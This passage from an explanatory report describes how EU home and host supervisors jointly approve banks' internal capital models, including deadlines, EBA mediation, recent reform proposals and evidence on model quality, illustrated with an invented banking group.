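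However, the six months start on the day the home supervisor receives the complete application, or the last missing piece of it, so they include the weeks the supervisors spend checking. The home supervisor has to confirm the starting date to the bank and the host supervisors, which makes later disputes about the deadline less likely.

Nobody can extend or suspend the six-month period. In 2014 the EBA noted that supervisors usually ask for more data while they examine a model, and that waiting for answers leaves them less time for their own work. Each authority also needs time to get its official position approved internally. The EBA said that a supervisor that ran out of time might have no realistic option except to reject the application for lack of information, and the bank might then appeal. It regarded these as drawbacks of the Capital Requirements Regulation, which it had no power to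 change.

Supervisors therefore have good reason to be strict about completeness, because this is the only stage when waiting for the bank does not use up the six months. The EBA expected that banks would submit extra documents in case someone asked for them, which would make more work for both sides.

### Dividing the work

Within six weeks of receiving the complete application, the supervisors must also agree on a timetable and decide who examines what. The timetable includes dates for the assessment reports, the draft decision, the written agreements and, if the supervisors want one, a discussion with the bank. The supervisors tell the bank only when to expect that discussion and roughly when to expect the decision.

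If the supervisors disagree about the timetable, the home supervisor sets it after considering the hosts' views. Without this rule, an argument about the dates could use up much of the six months. But a home supervisor that gave the hosts four weeks for their reports and took ten for its own drafting would limit what the hosts could find out. The European Commission therefore requires the timetable to reflect the complexity of each authority's tasks and, as far as possible, the other examinations the college has planned.

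The home supervisor has a casting vote only on the timetable. No rule settles a deadlock over how to divide the work, but the supervisors must consider how complex the application is, how much it matters to each bank, the type and location of the risks, and whether each authority can do its share and give a fully reasoned opinion. A small authority with two model specialists might leave most of the statistical tests to the home supervisor and concentrate on the local data.

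When a risk lies in one country and the bank manages it in another, the authorities of the two countries must have separate responsibilities. Suppose a team at the parent in A approves the mortgages in B and records the defaults. B's supervisor would examine whether the model suits B's borrowers, house prices and courts, while A's would examine how the team applies the lending criteria and whether its records are accurate. Working alone, A's supervisor might miss that a well-run office was using a model unsuited to B, and B's might approve a sensible model without noticing that it was getting bad data from the office in A.

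B's supervisor also depends on A's findings because Article 20 requires the supervisors to let a parent and its subsidiaries meet the qualifying criteria together when the group uses a credit-risk model on a unified basis. B's supervisor cannot refuse the model just because the local subsidiary has no modelling department of its own, so it has to know whether the department in A does the job properly.

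Before these rules took effect, the EBA asked national authorities to rate the expected costs and benefits of each step on a scale from 0 to 4. Eighteen replied. Both home and host supervisors expected the costs of agreeing on a timetable to slightly exceed the benefits. Hosts rated the costs at 3.04 and the benefits at 2.83. For the completeness check, the assessment reports and the rules on model changes, both groups expected the benefits to slightly exceed the costs. The EBA classed the differences as negligible.

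### A calendar for the invented group

Suppose the group applies on 1 March. B's supervisor notices that the file lacks data on how much the bank recovered from borrowers who defaulted in B, which the bank supplies on 20 May. The supervisors chose the four dates from 15 September to 13 November. The other dates follow from the example and the legal time limits.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The home supervisor receives the application |
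| 11 March | Last day for forwarding it to B and C |
| 12 April | The six-week check ends, and the home supervisor tells the bank what is missing |
| 20 May | The missing data arrive and the six months start |
| 30 May | Last day for forwarding the data to B and C |
| 1 July | Last day for the second completeness check and for setting the timetable |
| 15 September | The hosts' assessment reports are due |
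| 9 October | The home supervisor circulates a draft decision |
| 30 October | It sends out the final draft |
| 13 November | The hosts' written agreements are due |
| 20 November | The joint decision is due |

The period from 20 May to 20 November has 184 days. If the second completeness check takes the full six weeks, 142 days remain, or about 20 weeks. In this timetable, the authorities spend 76 of those days examining the model and writing their reports, and the other 66 on discussion, drafting and signatures. If the bank took three weeks to answer an important question in August, the authorities could have as few as 55 days to examine the part of the model that the question concerned.

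Supervisors will have much more time if they start reading the file at once instead of waiting for every formal step to finish. The European Commission recognises that they can do some tasks in parallel, and B's specialists have had most of the file since March.

The bank waits nearly nine months from its first application to the decision. If the application had been complete on 1 March, the decision would have been due on 1 September. If the data that arrived on 20 May had also been incomplete, the deadline would have been postponed again. The regulation does not limit the number of rounds, so an application could go back and forth for a long time without anyone missing the six-month deadline.

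### The annex for third-country supervisors

Suppose the group also wants to use the model for the loans of its subsidiary in F, a country outside the EU. These loans count towards the group's capital requirement, so the EU supervisors need to know whether the model works on them. The home supervisor may therefore invite F's authority to contribute, if that authority takes part in the college.

The two authorities first agree on what F's supervisor will examine. Its contribution then becomes an annex to the home supervisor's assessment report. The home supervisor must tell the hosts how far F's supervisor was involved and how much the report benefited from its involvement. If B's supervisor does not trust the work done in F, it can give those conclusions less weight. The home supervisor needs express consent from B's supervisor before showing B's assessment report to F's supervisor.

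This arrangement brings in local knowledge while leaving the decision to authorities that must apply EU law. However, it does not bind F's supervisor, which can still refuse the model when setting the local subsidiary's own requirement. Respondents to the 2024 consultation said differences between EU and foreign requirements added to their compliance work, especially for local models that a third-country supervisor oversees. They asked for clearer guidance on cooperation. The EBA replied that the existing rules already encouraged cooperation and that it had no mandate here to align different countries' requirements.

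### Reports, drafts and signatures

Each authority writes an assessment report that says whether the supervisors should grant the permission and why. The report may also propose conditions and recommendations. The bank must meet the conditions before it uses the permission. For example, B's supervisor might require the bank to raise its loss estimates for rural homes, where it has few past sales. A recommendation deals with a deficiency that need not delay the use of the model, such as poor documentation.

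If one supervisor would accept the model and another would refuse it, they may still be able to compromise by approving it with conditions that make it stricter. The ECB often attaches limits to its approvals. About a fifth of its model decisions between January 2021 and March 2023 imposed a limit that reduced the bank's main capital ratio by more than 0.1 percentage points, according to the ECB's *Internal models supervision* (2023). Many of these decisions did not involve other authorities, so they show how supervisors use conditions in general but are weak evidence of how countries bargain over them.

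The hosts send their reports to the home supervisor, which forwards each one to the other hosts for whom it is relevant. C's supervisor might never see B's report if the home supervisor thinks it concerns only B's housing market. This reduces paperwork, but C's supervisor could miss a problem with the model that also affects the bank's subsidiary in C.

After discussing the reports with the hosts, the home supervisor drafts the decision. The draft must list the banks that may use the model and briefly describe the results for each. It also gives the starting date, any conditions or recommendations, and the bank's deadline for addressing them. The home supervisor can discuss the draft with the hosts and revise it. In some countries the law also requires it to consult the bank.

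The home supervisor then sends the hosts a final draft with a deadline for their written agreement, which they can give by email. Even a host with no objections must reply, and there is no joint decision until every host has agreed in writing. Unlike in the completeness check, the others cannot assume that C's supervisor agrees if it does not reply.

The difference arises because a host that overlooked a missing document can request it later, whereas a wrong approval may leave its subsidiary with too little capital for years. A written agreement also shows that someone at the authority took responsibility for the decision. The drawback is that a single host can prevent a joint decision, though the home supervisor may then be able to decide on its own.

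The home supervisor gives the finished decision to the bank, and the authorities explain it to the banks in their own countries where necessary. Some countries must then turn the decision into a national permission. In 2014 a respondent suggested a six-week limit for this step, but the EBA answered that this was a matter for national law. The invented group could therefore receive its decision on 20 November but have to wait before using the model in one of the three countries.

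### Changing an approved model

Material changes and extensions to an approved model go through the same steps, but involve only the supervisors of the affected banks. If the group changes the way its model treats homes in B, C's supervisor is not involved. The timetable must be proportionate to the change. When the change affects banks in only one member state, the home supervisor must take as little time as possible over its own part. Some authorities had told the EBA that they feared delays to changes that mattered mainly to one country.

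For credit-risk models, the EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) describe three categories of model change. A bank needs permission for a material change. For some smaller changes, it must notify its supervisors at least two months in advance, which gives them time to object that the change is material. The bank can report all other changes afterwards.

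Some changes are material because of what they alter, whatever their effect on capital. Others are material because they reduce risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5% of the group's credit-risk total, or by at least 15% of the amount for the loans that the rating system covers. A rating system is the model together with the data and processes around it. If the group lowered the modelled risk weight of its mortgages in B from 15% to 12%, the risk-weighted assets for those loans would fall by a fifth, so the group would need permission.

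The EBA wants banks to add together similar modifications to the same rating system and test their combined effect, so that banks can't stay under the thresholds by splitting a change. A bank may still test the parts separately if it introduces them over more than a year, splitting makes the work more efficient, and the bank notifies its supervisor of the plan.

### Why approval can take years

Banks say the process takes much longer than the six-month deadline suggests. In the 2024 consultation on the joint procedure, respondents told the EBA that final approval could come several years after the first application, when the data behind the model might already be out of date. They suggested writing a six-month limit into the detailed rules.

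The EBA replied that it could not deal with the matter in the detailed rules and that the Capital Requirements Regulation already contained that limit. It acknowledged that the process was complex, with inspections at the bank, correspondence, follow-up work and a lot of coordination within and between authorities. But the authorities regarded the procedure as robust after nearly ten years of experience, and the EBA changed only what new legislation required.

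The answer does not explain how a procedure with a six-month limit can last for years. The consultation drew only three responses, but the complaint is more convincing because similar ones came up in a consultation on model changes that ended in March 2025 and drew 18. Respondents said that some banks in the SSM had waited several years for approval of a material change. This time the EBA agreed that there were "undue delays". It blamed them partly on the number of material changes, which had strained supervisors' resources, and partly on the way authorities had organised the approval process.

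Both sets of responses included approvals that did not need a joint decision. Banks that deal only with the ECB can therefore face long waits too, so disagreement between home and host supervisors is unlikely to be the main cause. This also helps explain why supervisors were satisfied with the joint procedure. The rules for working together may be adequate while there are too few specialists to examine all the models.

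Much of the work happens before the legal period starts. On its *Internal model investigations* page, the ECB asks banks to confirm the intended application date at least four months ahead and submit a preliminary package at least two months ahead. If the ECB were the home supervisor of the invented group, the bank would have to confirm its date by 1 November for an application on 1 March. The decision on 20 November would then come more than a year after that notice, and the six-month limit would apply to less than half of that time.

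Early notice lets the ECB book inspectors. They check the data, the computer systems and how the bank uses the model in its business, and they test how well the model predicts losses. In the period the ECB reviewed in 2023, investigations produced an average of 17 findings each. Organising such an investigation from scratch would be hard in the 76 days the calendar leaves for assessment.

Banks cause some of the delays themselves. The ECB complained that too many banks postponed or cancelled planned applications because they were not ready in time or their documents were poor. Some withdrew an application after the investigation had started. The ECB has an interest in blaming the banks, as they do in blaming slow supervisors. Both explanations can be true, because a poor application takes up inspectors' time that other banks are waiting for.

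The usual approval time is hard to establish. The ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025) calls the time needed to approve material model changes "currently lengthy" but gives no average. It does give an average for the ECB's checks on the suitability of bank managers and board members, which took 97 days in 2024, down from 109 in 2023. A comparable figure for models, split into time before and after the application is complete, would show how much of the wait the legal deadline covers.

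Delay can also harm the quality of supervision. Some changes fix a model that underestimates risk, and the bank has to keep using the faulty version until it is allowed to introduce the fix. Koranyi reported for Reuters in *ECB to speed up approval of banks capital risk model changes* that banks may also have to run the old and new models side by side for long periods.

### Fewer and faster approvals

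On 30 March 2026 the EBA and the ECB each announced a way to reduce the backlog. The EBA would classify fewer changes as material. A complete redesign, such as replacing a simple regression with a neural network, would still need permission even if it hardly affected capital. Some basic changes to how a bank defines default or estimates losses would also still need permission. But many other changes that now need it, such as recalibrating a model after improving its data, would need it only if they exceeded a threshold. The new criteria apply only after the Commission adopts them and they appear in the Official Journal.

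The EBA considered relying on the thresholds alone, but that would have removed about 70% of the material changes of the previous three years, which it thought too many. Some important changes have little immediate effect on capital, and their consequences appear only at another point in the economic cycle.

The new criteria could reduce a host's influence. Suppose the mortgage model covers loans in both A and B, with risk-weighted assets of €6 billion in A and €1.5 billion in B. After improving its data, the bank recalibrates the model, and the average risk weight in B falls from 15% to 10%. Risk-weighted assets in B drop by €0.5 billion, which is a third of B's total under the model but less than 7% of the total for the whole rating system, well under the 15% threshold. If the group's credit-risk total were €80 billion, the change would also be under the 1.5% threshold. B's supervisor would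 get two months' notice and could argue that the change was material for some other reason, but the bank would no longer automatically need its agreement.

The ECB's reform lets banks introduce material model changes sooner and postpones the detailed inspection. Since 1 October 2026, a bank can start using a changed credit-risk model shortly after it submits a complete application, as the ECB (2026) announced. An independent control unit within the bank must first credibly confirm that the model complies with the rules. The ECB also requires the unit to confirm that the bank has met all obligations from earlier decisions on the model, and requires the bank to be ready to introduce the change within three months of the decision.

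To stop banks from gaining too much from an untested change, the ECB limits the immediate reduction in the capital requirement to 2%. The earlier change in risk weight from 15% to 12% would lower the requirement for the €10 billion of mortgages from €120 million to €96 million, but under the fast procedure the bank would have to hold at least €117.6 million until inspectors had examined the model. For an extension to new loans, the requirement cannot initially fall below its current level.

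This removes much of the benefit of submitting a weak model in the hope that nobody looks closely. It also means the bank's own staff are the first to judge whether the model complies, and the ECB may inspect it much later. In 2025 the ECB carried out 74 inspections of internal models, more than 90% of them because banks had applied for a new model or a material change. It now wants to choose more inspections based on risk.

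For sensitive cases, the ECB can still require an inspection before the bank uses the changed model. The consultancy KPMG points out that the ECB has not clearly defined which cases are sensitive, so its supervisors keep some discretion. KPMG also warns that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change it has already made.

The ECB can grant fast approval on its own only if it supervises every bank the change affects. If the mortgage model also covered loans in C and C was outside the SSM, C's authority would still have to take part in a joint decision. That authority would have to decide whether it, too, was willing to rely on the bank's control staff and wait for an inspection.

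## What happens when supervisors disagree

Suppose B's supervisor refuses to sign the final draft. It believes the mortgage model underestimates losses in B and wants the subsidiary to stay on the standardised approach, while the supervisors in A and C want to grant the permission. The six months run out on 20 November without a joint decision.

The home supervisor then decides alone after considering the hosts' views, and must give full reasons in writing. Article 20(4) of the Capital Requirements Regulation keeps this fallback rule from the 2006 directive. Article 20(7) obliges the hosts to apply the decision, so B's supervisor would have to let the subsidiary use the model despite considering it inadequate. The subsidiary also could not use a model that the home supervisor had rejected, even if B's supervisor thought it was sound.

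Before the home supervisor decides, B's supervisor can ask the EBA for advice, which the home supervisor may reject, or refer the dispute to the EBA for binding mediation.

### Advice or a binding decision

Articles 10 to 12 of the Commission's 2016 regulation on the joint procedure apply if the six months pass without agreement. The home supervisor must then consult the EBA if any host requests it, and may also do so on its own initiative. If it consults the EBA, its decision must explain any departure from the EBA's advice. The decision otherwise covers the same items as a joint decision, including any conditions, and the home supervisor must send it to the bank and the hosts without delay.

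A host that wants the EBA's advice should ask for it early, because the home supervisor gets extra time to consider the advice only if it consulted the EBA within the six months. If B's supervisor first asks on 25 November, the home supervisor must consult the EBA but still has to decide by 20 December, and the EBA has no deadline for answering.

Article 19 of the EBA's founding regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010), provides a stronger remedy, binding mediation. The EBA first tries to help the authorities agree. If that fails, it may order them to take or refrain from a specific action, and they must comply. If an authority disobeys and the bank therefore breaks rules that apply to it directly, the EBA can address a decision to the bank itself.

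For a model, B's supervisor must refer the dispute to the EBA by 20 November, before the home supervisor has formally overruled it. It loses the right to refer the dispute if it signs a joint decision. The six months also count as the conciliation period, so a referral on 18 November would leave two days for mediation, while one in mid-September, when the hosts' reports are due, would leave about two months.

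After a referral, the home supervisor must wait for any decision the EBA takes and then decide in line with it. The EBA has one month. The calendar for the invented group could continue in three ways:

| What happens by 20 November | Next step | Home supervisor's decision due |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody involves the EBA | The home supervisor decides alone | 20 December |
| The home supervisor consults the EBA on 6 November | The EBA gives its advice on, say, 4 December | 4 January |
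| B's supervisor refers the dispute | The EBA decides by 20 December | 20 January |

The EBA might also make no decision. The home supervisor would presumably then decide alone, but the 2016 regulation sets no date for this case.

A government can delay matters further if it believes that the EBA's decision interferes with its fiscal responsibilities. It has two weeks to give notice that its authority will not carry out the decision, and this notice suspends the decision. The government must explain how the decision affects its budget, and the regulation prohibits objections to decisions that have no significant fiscal effect. The EBA then has a month to reconsider. If it stands by its decision, the Council, where the member states' ministers vote, has two months to confirm it by a majority of the votes cast. Without that confirmation, the decision lapses. In the example, this could take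 until 3 April.

### Who sits on the panel and who votes

The Chairperson of the European Banking Authority (EBA), a full-time official who does not represent a country, first checks that a request qualifies. The EBA's *Rules of procedure for the settlement of disagreements between competent authorities* (2020) require the Chairperson to refuse requests that are unsubstantiated, abusive or outside Article 19. If the request qualifies, the Chairperson acts as mediator.

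If mediation fails, a panel of the Chairperson and six others can draft a decision. The Chairperson proposes the six after an open call for participation. They cannot represent the authorities in dispute, have direct links to them or have an interest in the matter. Each panel member has one vote, and a proposal needs at least four votes. The panel can question the parties and outside experts, and must let the parties comment before it proposes a decision. A host supervisor might hesitate to reveal during mediation how far it would compromise, since the Chairperson may have spent weeks mediating before joining the panel.

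The EBA's Board of Supervisors makes the final decision. The head of each member state's banking supervisor has a vote on the Board. The ECB has a seat but no vote, even if it is the home supervisor in the dispute. The European Parliament and Council bar the parties to the dispute from the panel but do not expressly bar them from the Board's vote. However, a Board member must abstain if an interest could compromise their independence.

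The Board votes in writing within eight working days, and the proposal passes unless a majority of the members from countries inside the SSM, or a majority of those from countries outside it, objects. The Commission counted 21 national authorities inside the SSM and six outside in 2023, so 11 objections from the first group or four from the second would block a proposal. If three members object to voting in writing, the Board discusses the proposal, which then needs a majority of all voting members and a majority within each group to pass.

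The double majority stops either group from imposing a decision on the other, but for models a blocked vote helps the home supervisor. Suppose the ECB is the home supervisor and C's authority, which is outside the SSM, refers a dispute. Eleven authorities inside the SSM could block a proposal in C's favour, and the ECB would then probably decide alone. Four authorities outside the SSM could block a proposal in the ECB's favour, but C would gain nothing because the ECB would still decide.

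The EBA also has little time. Eight working days take up at least ten calendar days, which leaves the panel less than three weeks of the month to read the file, hear the parties and draft a decision. In that time, the panel could check whether the supervisors had applied the law correctly and considered the evidence from B, but it could hardly repeat a technical examination that had taken them months.

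### Different fallback rules for related questions

The rule that the home supervisor decides for everyone is not typical of EU banking law. Even Article 20 has a different rule for liquidity flows within a group, meaning payments that one bank in the group can expect from another. If supervisors disagree about special treatment for these flows, the subsidiary's supervisor decides, unless the home supervisor refers the matter to the EBA.

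Article 113 of the Capital Requirements Directive sets out a third arrangement, for capital required beyond the general minimum. The members of the college have four months to agree on how much of it the group and each of its banks need. If they don't agree, the home supervisor sets the requirement for the group, and each host supervisor sets the requirement for the subsidiary it supervises after considering the home supervisor's views. Either side can refer the dispute to the EBA for a binding decision.

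Hosts have the most freedom over liquidity waivers, which exempt banks in a group from meeting liquidity requirements individually so that the group can manage its liquid assets together. Under Article 21 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, each authority decides for its own bank if the six months pass without agreement. The EBA may mediate for up to three months but cannot impose a solution. An authority that then refuses the waiver must weigh the benefits and risks in both the parent's country and the subsidiary's, though nobody can overrule its conclusion under this procedure.

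| Question in dispute | Time to agree | Who decides without agreement | EBA's role after a timely referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of an internal model | Six months | Home supervisor, for everyone | Binding decision within one month |
| Special treatment of liquidity flows within the group | Six months | Host, for its subsidiary | Binding decision within one month |
| Extra capital | Four months | Home supervisor for the group, each host for its subsidiary | Binding decision within one month |
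| Liquidity waiver | Six months | Each authority, for its own bank | Non-binding mediation for up to three months |

### What B's supervisor could gain by bargaining

The fallback rule affects negotiations before anyone uses it, because each supervisor compares a proposed compromise with what would happen if the talks failed. In the invented group, the supervisors are arguing over the €160 million difference between the standardised requirement of €280 million and the modelled requirement of €120 million.

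Suppose first that nobody could go to the EBA. Under the rule for models, the home supervisor could refuse every concession and, a month later, get €120 million. B's supervisor could rely only on persuasion and the home supervisor's wish for good relations. If the rule for extra capital applied instead, B's supervisor could refuse every concession and keep €280 million in the subsidiary, even though the evidence about mortgages would be the same.

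The possibility of a binding EBA decision brings the two positions closer together. Suppose both supervisors believe there is a 50% chance that a referral would end without an EBA decision, so that the fallback rule applied. If the EBA did decide, they think it would be equally likely to choose 35% or 15%. B's supervisor would then have a 25% chance of getting an EBA decision in its favour, and so would the home supervisor. With the home supervisor deciding by default, the expected capital requirement is:

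75% × €120 million + 25% × €280 million = €160 million

With the host deciding by default, it is:

75% × €280 million + 25% × €120 million = €240 million

| Fallback rule applied to the dispute | Requirement if the EBA takes no decision | Expected requirement | Equivalent risk weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home supervisor decides, EBA can overrule it | €120 million | €160 million | 20% |
| Host decides, EBA can overrule it | €280 million | €240 million | 30% |
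| Host decides, EBA can only mediate | €280 million | €280 million | 35% |

Under the actual rule for models, B's supervisor might therefore accept a compromise that raised the average risk weight from 15% to about 20%. Under the rule for extra capital, it would have little reason to accept less than 30%. If mediation were non-binding, the home supervisor would have to convince B's supervisor that the model was sound.

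If the EBA were certain to decide every dispute and equally likely to support either side, the expected requirement would be €200 million, whichever supervisor decided by default. The less likely the EBA is to decide, the more power the fallback rule gives that supervisor.

The supervisors would need a technical justification to settle on a risk weight of 20%, such as higher loss estimates for rural homes in B. They also have to work together on the group's capital, inspections and recovery plan for years afterwards, so they can bargain over more than the amount of capital. B's supervisor might give way on the mortgage model in return for a promise to inspect it within a year, or the home supervisor might make a concession because it will need B's help with an inspection.

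Delay gives B's supervisor some leverage too, because the subsidiary keeps using the standardised approach until it gets permission. If holding capital costs the group 8% a year more than borrowing, each month of waiting costs it about €1.1 million on the €160 million. A referral could add a month to the wait, and avoiding that might be worth a small concession. But the group bears this cost, and the home supervisor has no duty to save it money.

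### Should the home supervisor have the last word?

The first argument for letting the home supervisor decide is that someone has to. If every host had a veto, C's supervisor could block a model for the whole group, even though the subsidiary it supervises makes up 0.5% of that group. The bank would have to satisfy whichever supervisor was strictest on each point, and a host could use its veto to win concessions on unrelated matters.

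A host could have the final say over its own subsidiary without a veto over the group, as it does under the rule for extra capital. But the same mortgages would then carry different risk weights in the subsidiary's and the group's calculations, and neither the group's managers nor the home supervisor could easily compare risk in B with risk elsewhere.

The home supervisor also has the widest view of the group. If each host insisted on extra capital, every subsidiary might look safe while the parent had too little left to support one that got into trouble. Capital that the group must hold in B cannot readily cover a loss in C. A host has little reason to consider this risk, since its job is to protect the subsidiary in its own country.

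But if the model is wrong, much of the damage occurs in the host country. If the subsidiary's losses exceed its capital, the parent may be unable or unwilling to rescue it, particularly if the parent has also suffered losses. B's deposit guarantee scheme and borrowers would then be harmed by a decision that B's supervisor had opposed. The home supervisor answers to institutions in its own country rather than in B, and may be too lenient towards a large bank based there.

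A failing subsidiary can damage the whole group, so the home supervisor also has something to lose. But the home supervisor's interests only partly match B's, because a subsidiary can matter far more to B than to the group. The EBA is supposed to correct for this difference, so its willingness to decide disputes is very important to hosts.

The separate rule for extra capital answers part of the objection. B's supervisor has to apply the decision on the model, but it can still argue in the college that the subsidiary needs more capital than the model implies. If it could show that the model missed a risk worth €60 million, it could ask for that amount on top of the €120 million. If the college did not agree, B's supervisor would decide for the subsidiary unless someone referred the matter to the EBA. In exceptional circumstances, it can ask for a review before the next annual decision in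 a written request with full reasons.

B's supervisor could not safely use this power to reverse the decision on the model. If it demanded the full €160 million and only repeated its old objections, the home supervisor could refer the case and argue that B was refusing to apply a binding decision. But B's supervisor could still make a smaller, well-supported demand, which gives the home supervisor a reason to take B's objections seriously during the model review. If the home supervisor ignores them, B's supervisor may raise them again a few months later under a rule that favours B.

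The host supervisor also keeps its liquidity powers under Article 105 of the directive when the home supervisor decides alone. B's supervisor can still require the subsidiary to hold more liquid assets, which would help it pay depositors who withdrew their money. These assets would not replace the missing capital, because a subsidiary can have plenty of cash and still owe more than it owns.

The home supervisor therefore has a good claim to decide whether a shared model measures risk properly, but a weaker one to decide how much capital a subsidiary in another country needs. EU law roughly follows this division, although discussions of extra capital start from the model's result, and the host has to justify any increase it wants.

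### Few cases, and no published decision on a model

When the European Court of Auditors examined the EBA for its 2014 report, no national authority had yet requested binding mediation. There had been signs of disagreement, but supervisors generally preferred to settle it between themselves, and some told the auditors they were unwilling to take disputes to the EBA. EBA staff had worked hard to resolve disputes informally, and the EBA had begun a few non-binding mediations after investigating possible breaches of EU law.

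A small host country might also have hesitated because it could reasonably doubt that the Board of Supervisors would judge a dispute with a large home country on its merits. Board members must act only in the interest of the EU as a whole, but the auditors found that most of them stated their national positions at a meeting in February 2013. EBA representatives and national supervisors also told the auditors that members mainly represented national interests.

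This evidence came from one meeting and a set of interviews, when the EBA was about two years old. Lawmakers have since changed the procedure. Panel members used to come from the Board, but the Chairperson now has to look for them through an open call. A Board member who dislikes the panel's proposal must now actively object, because abstentions do not count. But the heads of the national authorities still have the final vote, so the problem the auditors described could still arise.

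By November 2017 the EBA had received nine requests for mediation, three binding and six non-binding, according to a Commission report in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2017)661* (2017). The authorities had settled all nine by agreement with the EBA's help. The Commission took this as a sign that mediation encourages joint decisions, though it acknowledged that experience was limited. Two of the cases concerned planning for failing banks. The Commission did not say what the other seven were about, so they could have included a dispute about a model.

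The EBA has published binding decisions in only two disputes, which it lists on the European Banking Authority's *Mediation* page. Neither concerned a model.

The earlier dispute was between the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that plans for the failure of large banks in the banking union, and the National Bank of Romania. They disagreed about the plans for two cross-border banking groups, and the Romanian authority asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to intervene. The EBA's *EBA issues first binding mediation decision between the SRB and the NBR* (2018) explains that mediation failed. The EBA ordered both sides to assess further whether the obstacles they had identified would prevent an orderly resolution, and to consider other strategies if they concluded that their preferred one would not work.

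The decision was binding, but it sent the central question back to the authorities. If the EBA treated the mortgage model the same way, it might order the supervisors to analyse the recovery data from B more carefully without choosing between 15% and 35%. Such an order could help B's supervisor if the home supervisor had ignored its evidence, but would help little if both had studied the same evidence and drawn different conclusions.

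The 2023 case was easier to settle with a specific answer. A bank had moved from Belgium's deposit guarantee scheme to Spain's, and the two schemes disagreed about which of its contributions should move with it. *EBA settles disagreement between the Spanish and Belgian deposit guarantee schemes* (2023) reports that the European Banking Authority required the Belgian scheme to transfer the last annual contribution. The EBA gave more weight to the period the payment covered than to the date the bank paid it. It also found that poor cooperation had delayed the matter and told both schemes to produce improvement plans. The dispute was about the meaning of a legal rule, whereas supervisors who disagree about a model may have to choose between uncertain estimates of future losses.

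The EBA's founding regulation requires it to publish any binding decision on a model, naming the authority or bank concerned and giving the main content. It can withhold this information to protect business secrets, a bank's legitimate interests or financial stability, so the public list might not be complete. Agreements reached through mediation are much harder to trace, because the Chairperson reports them to the Board of Supervisors without naming the parties unless they consent, and the EBA's annual report only summarises the types of dispute.

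The small number of cases could have very different explanations. The prospect of mediation may encourage supervisors to compromise, as the Commission suggested in 2017. Or host supervisors may stay silent because they expect to lose and do not want to damage relations with a home supervisor they depend on for information. The ECB also often acts for both the home and the host country, which reduces the number of possible disputes.

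The European Commission received 107 replies to a consultation for its review of the EBA and its sister agencies for insurance and securities markets. Its *On the operation of the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs)* (2022) reports that most respondents saw no need for additional tools to make supervision more consistent and thought the agencies had not fully used the ones they had. The Commission decided not to change the agencies' powers in this area. The replies covered many tools besides mediation, so they offer little evidence about why a host would accept a decision it disliked on a model.

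A count of the decisions that home supervisors have taken alone would be more informative. Since 2020, authorities have had to notify the EBA when they miss a deadline for agreement. If home supervisors had often decided alone and there had been no referrals, that would suggest hosts were giving up. If home supervisors had almost never decided alone, supervisors would at least be reaching joint decisions, even if some hosts signed only because they expected to lose.

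## Whether approved models were sound and comparable

Supervisors who approve a model want to know whether it predicts losses well. If they oversee several banks, they also want approved models to produce similar estimates for the same risk. Models can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Suppose 2% of a group of borrowers default each year. If two banks both estimate 1%, their estimates are consistent but too low. If one estimates 1% and the other 3%, their average is correct, but the first bank needs much less capital for the same loans.

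Most of the evidence concerns estimates of the probability of default (the chance that a borrower defaults within a year) and the loss given default (the share of the loan that the bank then loses). It rarely separates models that several countries approved together from those that one authority approved alone, so it shows how reliable approval was in general but gives only indirect clues about whether a second or third supervisor improved it.

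### The ECB's review of approved models

When the ECB became a bank supervisor in 2014, it inherited hundreds of models that national authorities had already approved. Many people suspected that the models' results differed between banks for reasons unrelated to risk. In early 2016 the ECB and the national authorities began re-inspecting the models, a project that ended with the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021).

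The inspectors examined nearly all approved models for market risk and counterparty credit risk. There were too many credit-risk models to do the same, so the ECB selected those that covered the most lending or appeared to perform poorly.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Banks | 65 |
| On-site investigations | 200 |
| Findings (deficiencies the bank had to address) | More than 5,800 |
| Findings of high severity | About 30% |
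| Decisions issued or in preparation | 253 |
| Decisions that limited the use of a model | 74% |
| Estimated increase in risk-weighted assets under the inspected models | 12%, or about €275 billion |

At the basic 8% requirement, a €275 billion increase in risk-weighted assets requires €22 billion more capital. Half of the investigations raised risk-weighted assets by 10% or less, but the average increase was 26%, so some models must have understated risk by far more than the rest.

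Loss given default caused the most trouble. When inspectors examined it in investigations of models for households and small firms, they raised at least one severe finding in 95% of cases, compared with 67% for the probability of default. The problem was more basic in models for large companies and financial institutions. These borrowers seldom default, so a bank may have few losses of its own to learn from. Some banks had used data that did not represent their loans.

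The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models if they fixed them and accepted limits in the meantime. In a few cases it doubted the estimates so much that it did not let the bank's risk-weighted assets fall below the standardised result.

### What the review shows about the first approvals

Three-quarters of the decisions contained a limit, so national authorities had evidently let banks use many models that needed correcting. The authorities had not necessarily been careless. The ECB attributed some findings to differences in how countries had understood the rules, or to a lack of guidance when banks built the models. Other findings concerned models that departed from draft EBA provisions not yet in force. A supervisor could have applied the 2008 rules correctly to a model that inspectors criticised ten years later.

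The 12% is also an uncertain measure of the original error. It may be too high for credit-risk models in general, because the ECB deliberately picked some that seemed weak. But it leaves out the effects of banks improving their models before the inspectors arrived, withdrawing applications or giving up a model. It also includes the effect of model changes that the ECB approved during the review, and relies on data from the start of each investigation.

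Market risk provides the clearest evidence about the supervisors themselves. Banks multiply the loss estimate from their model by at least three, and supervisors raise this multiplier if the model is weak. The ECB reset the multipliers of 30 banks with a single method, based on the number and severity of each bank's unresolved findings. The multipliers rose in half of the cases, but for eight banks the multiplier on the main loss estimate fell. Some models may have improved since the earlier decision, but the mixed result suggests that national supervisors had been inconsistent rather than uniformly lenient.

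The published totals combine models from joint decisions with those from purely national decisions, so they cannot show whether a host supervisor's participation reduced errors.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing standards by comparing several banks' estimates for the same borrower at the same time. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, did this with German loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. They studied 45 banks that had chosen to use internal models.

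German supervisors approved these banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under an approved model and others still awaiting approval. The bank estimated a probability of default for every loan, but the estimate affected its capital requirement only where the model had been approved. The researchers looked for firms that borrowed from two such banks, where one bank's loan was in an approved portfolio and the other's was in a portfolio still awaiting approval. Both banks had to estimate the same firm's probability of default, but only the first could reduce its capital requirement by estimating low.

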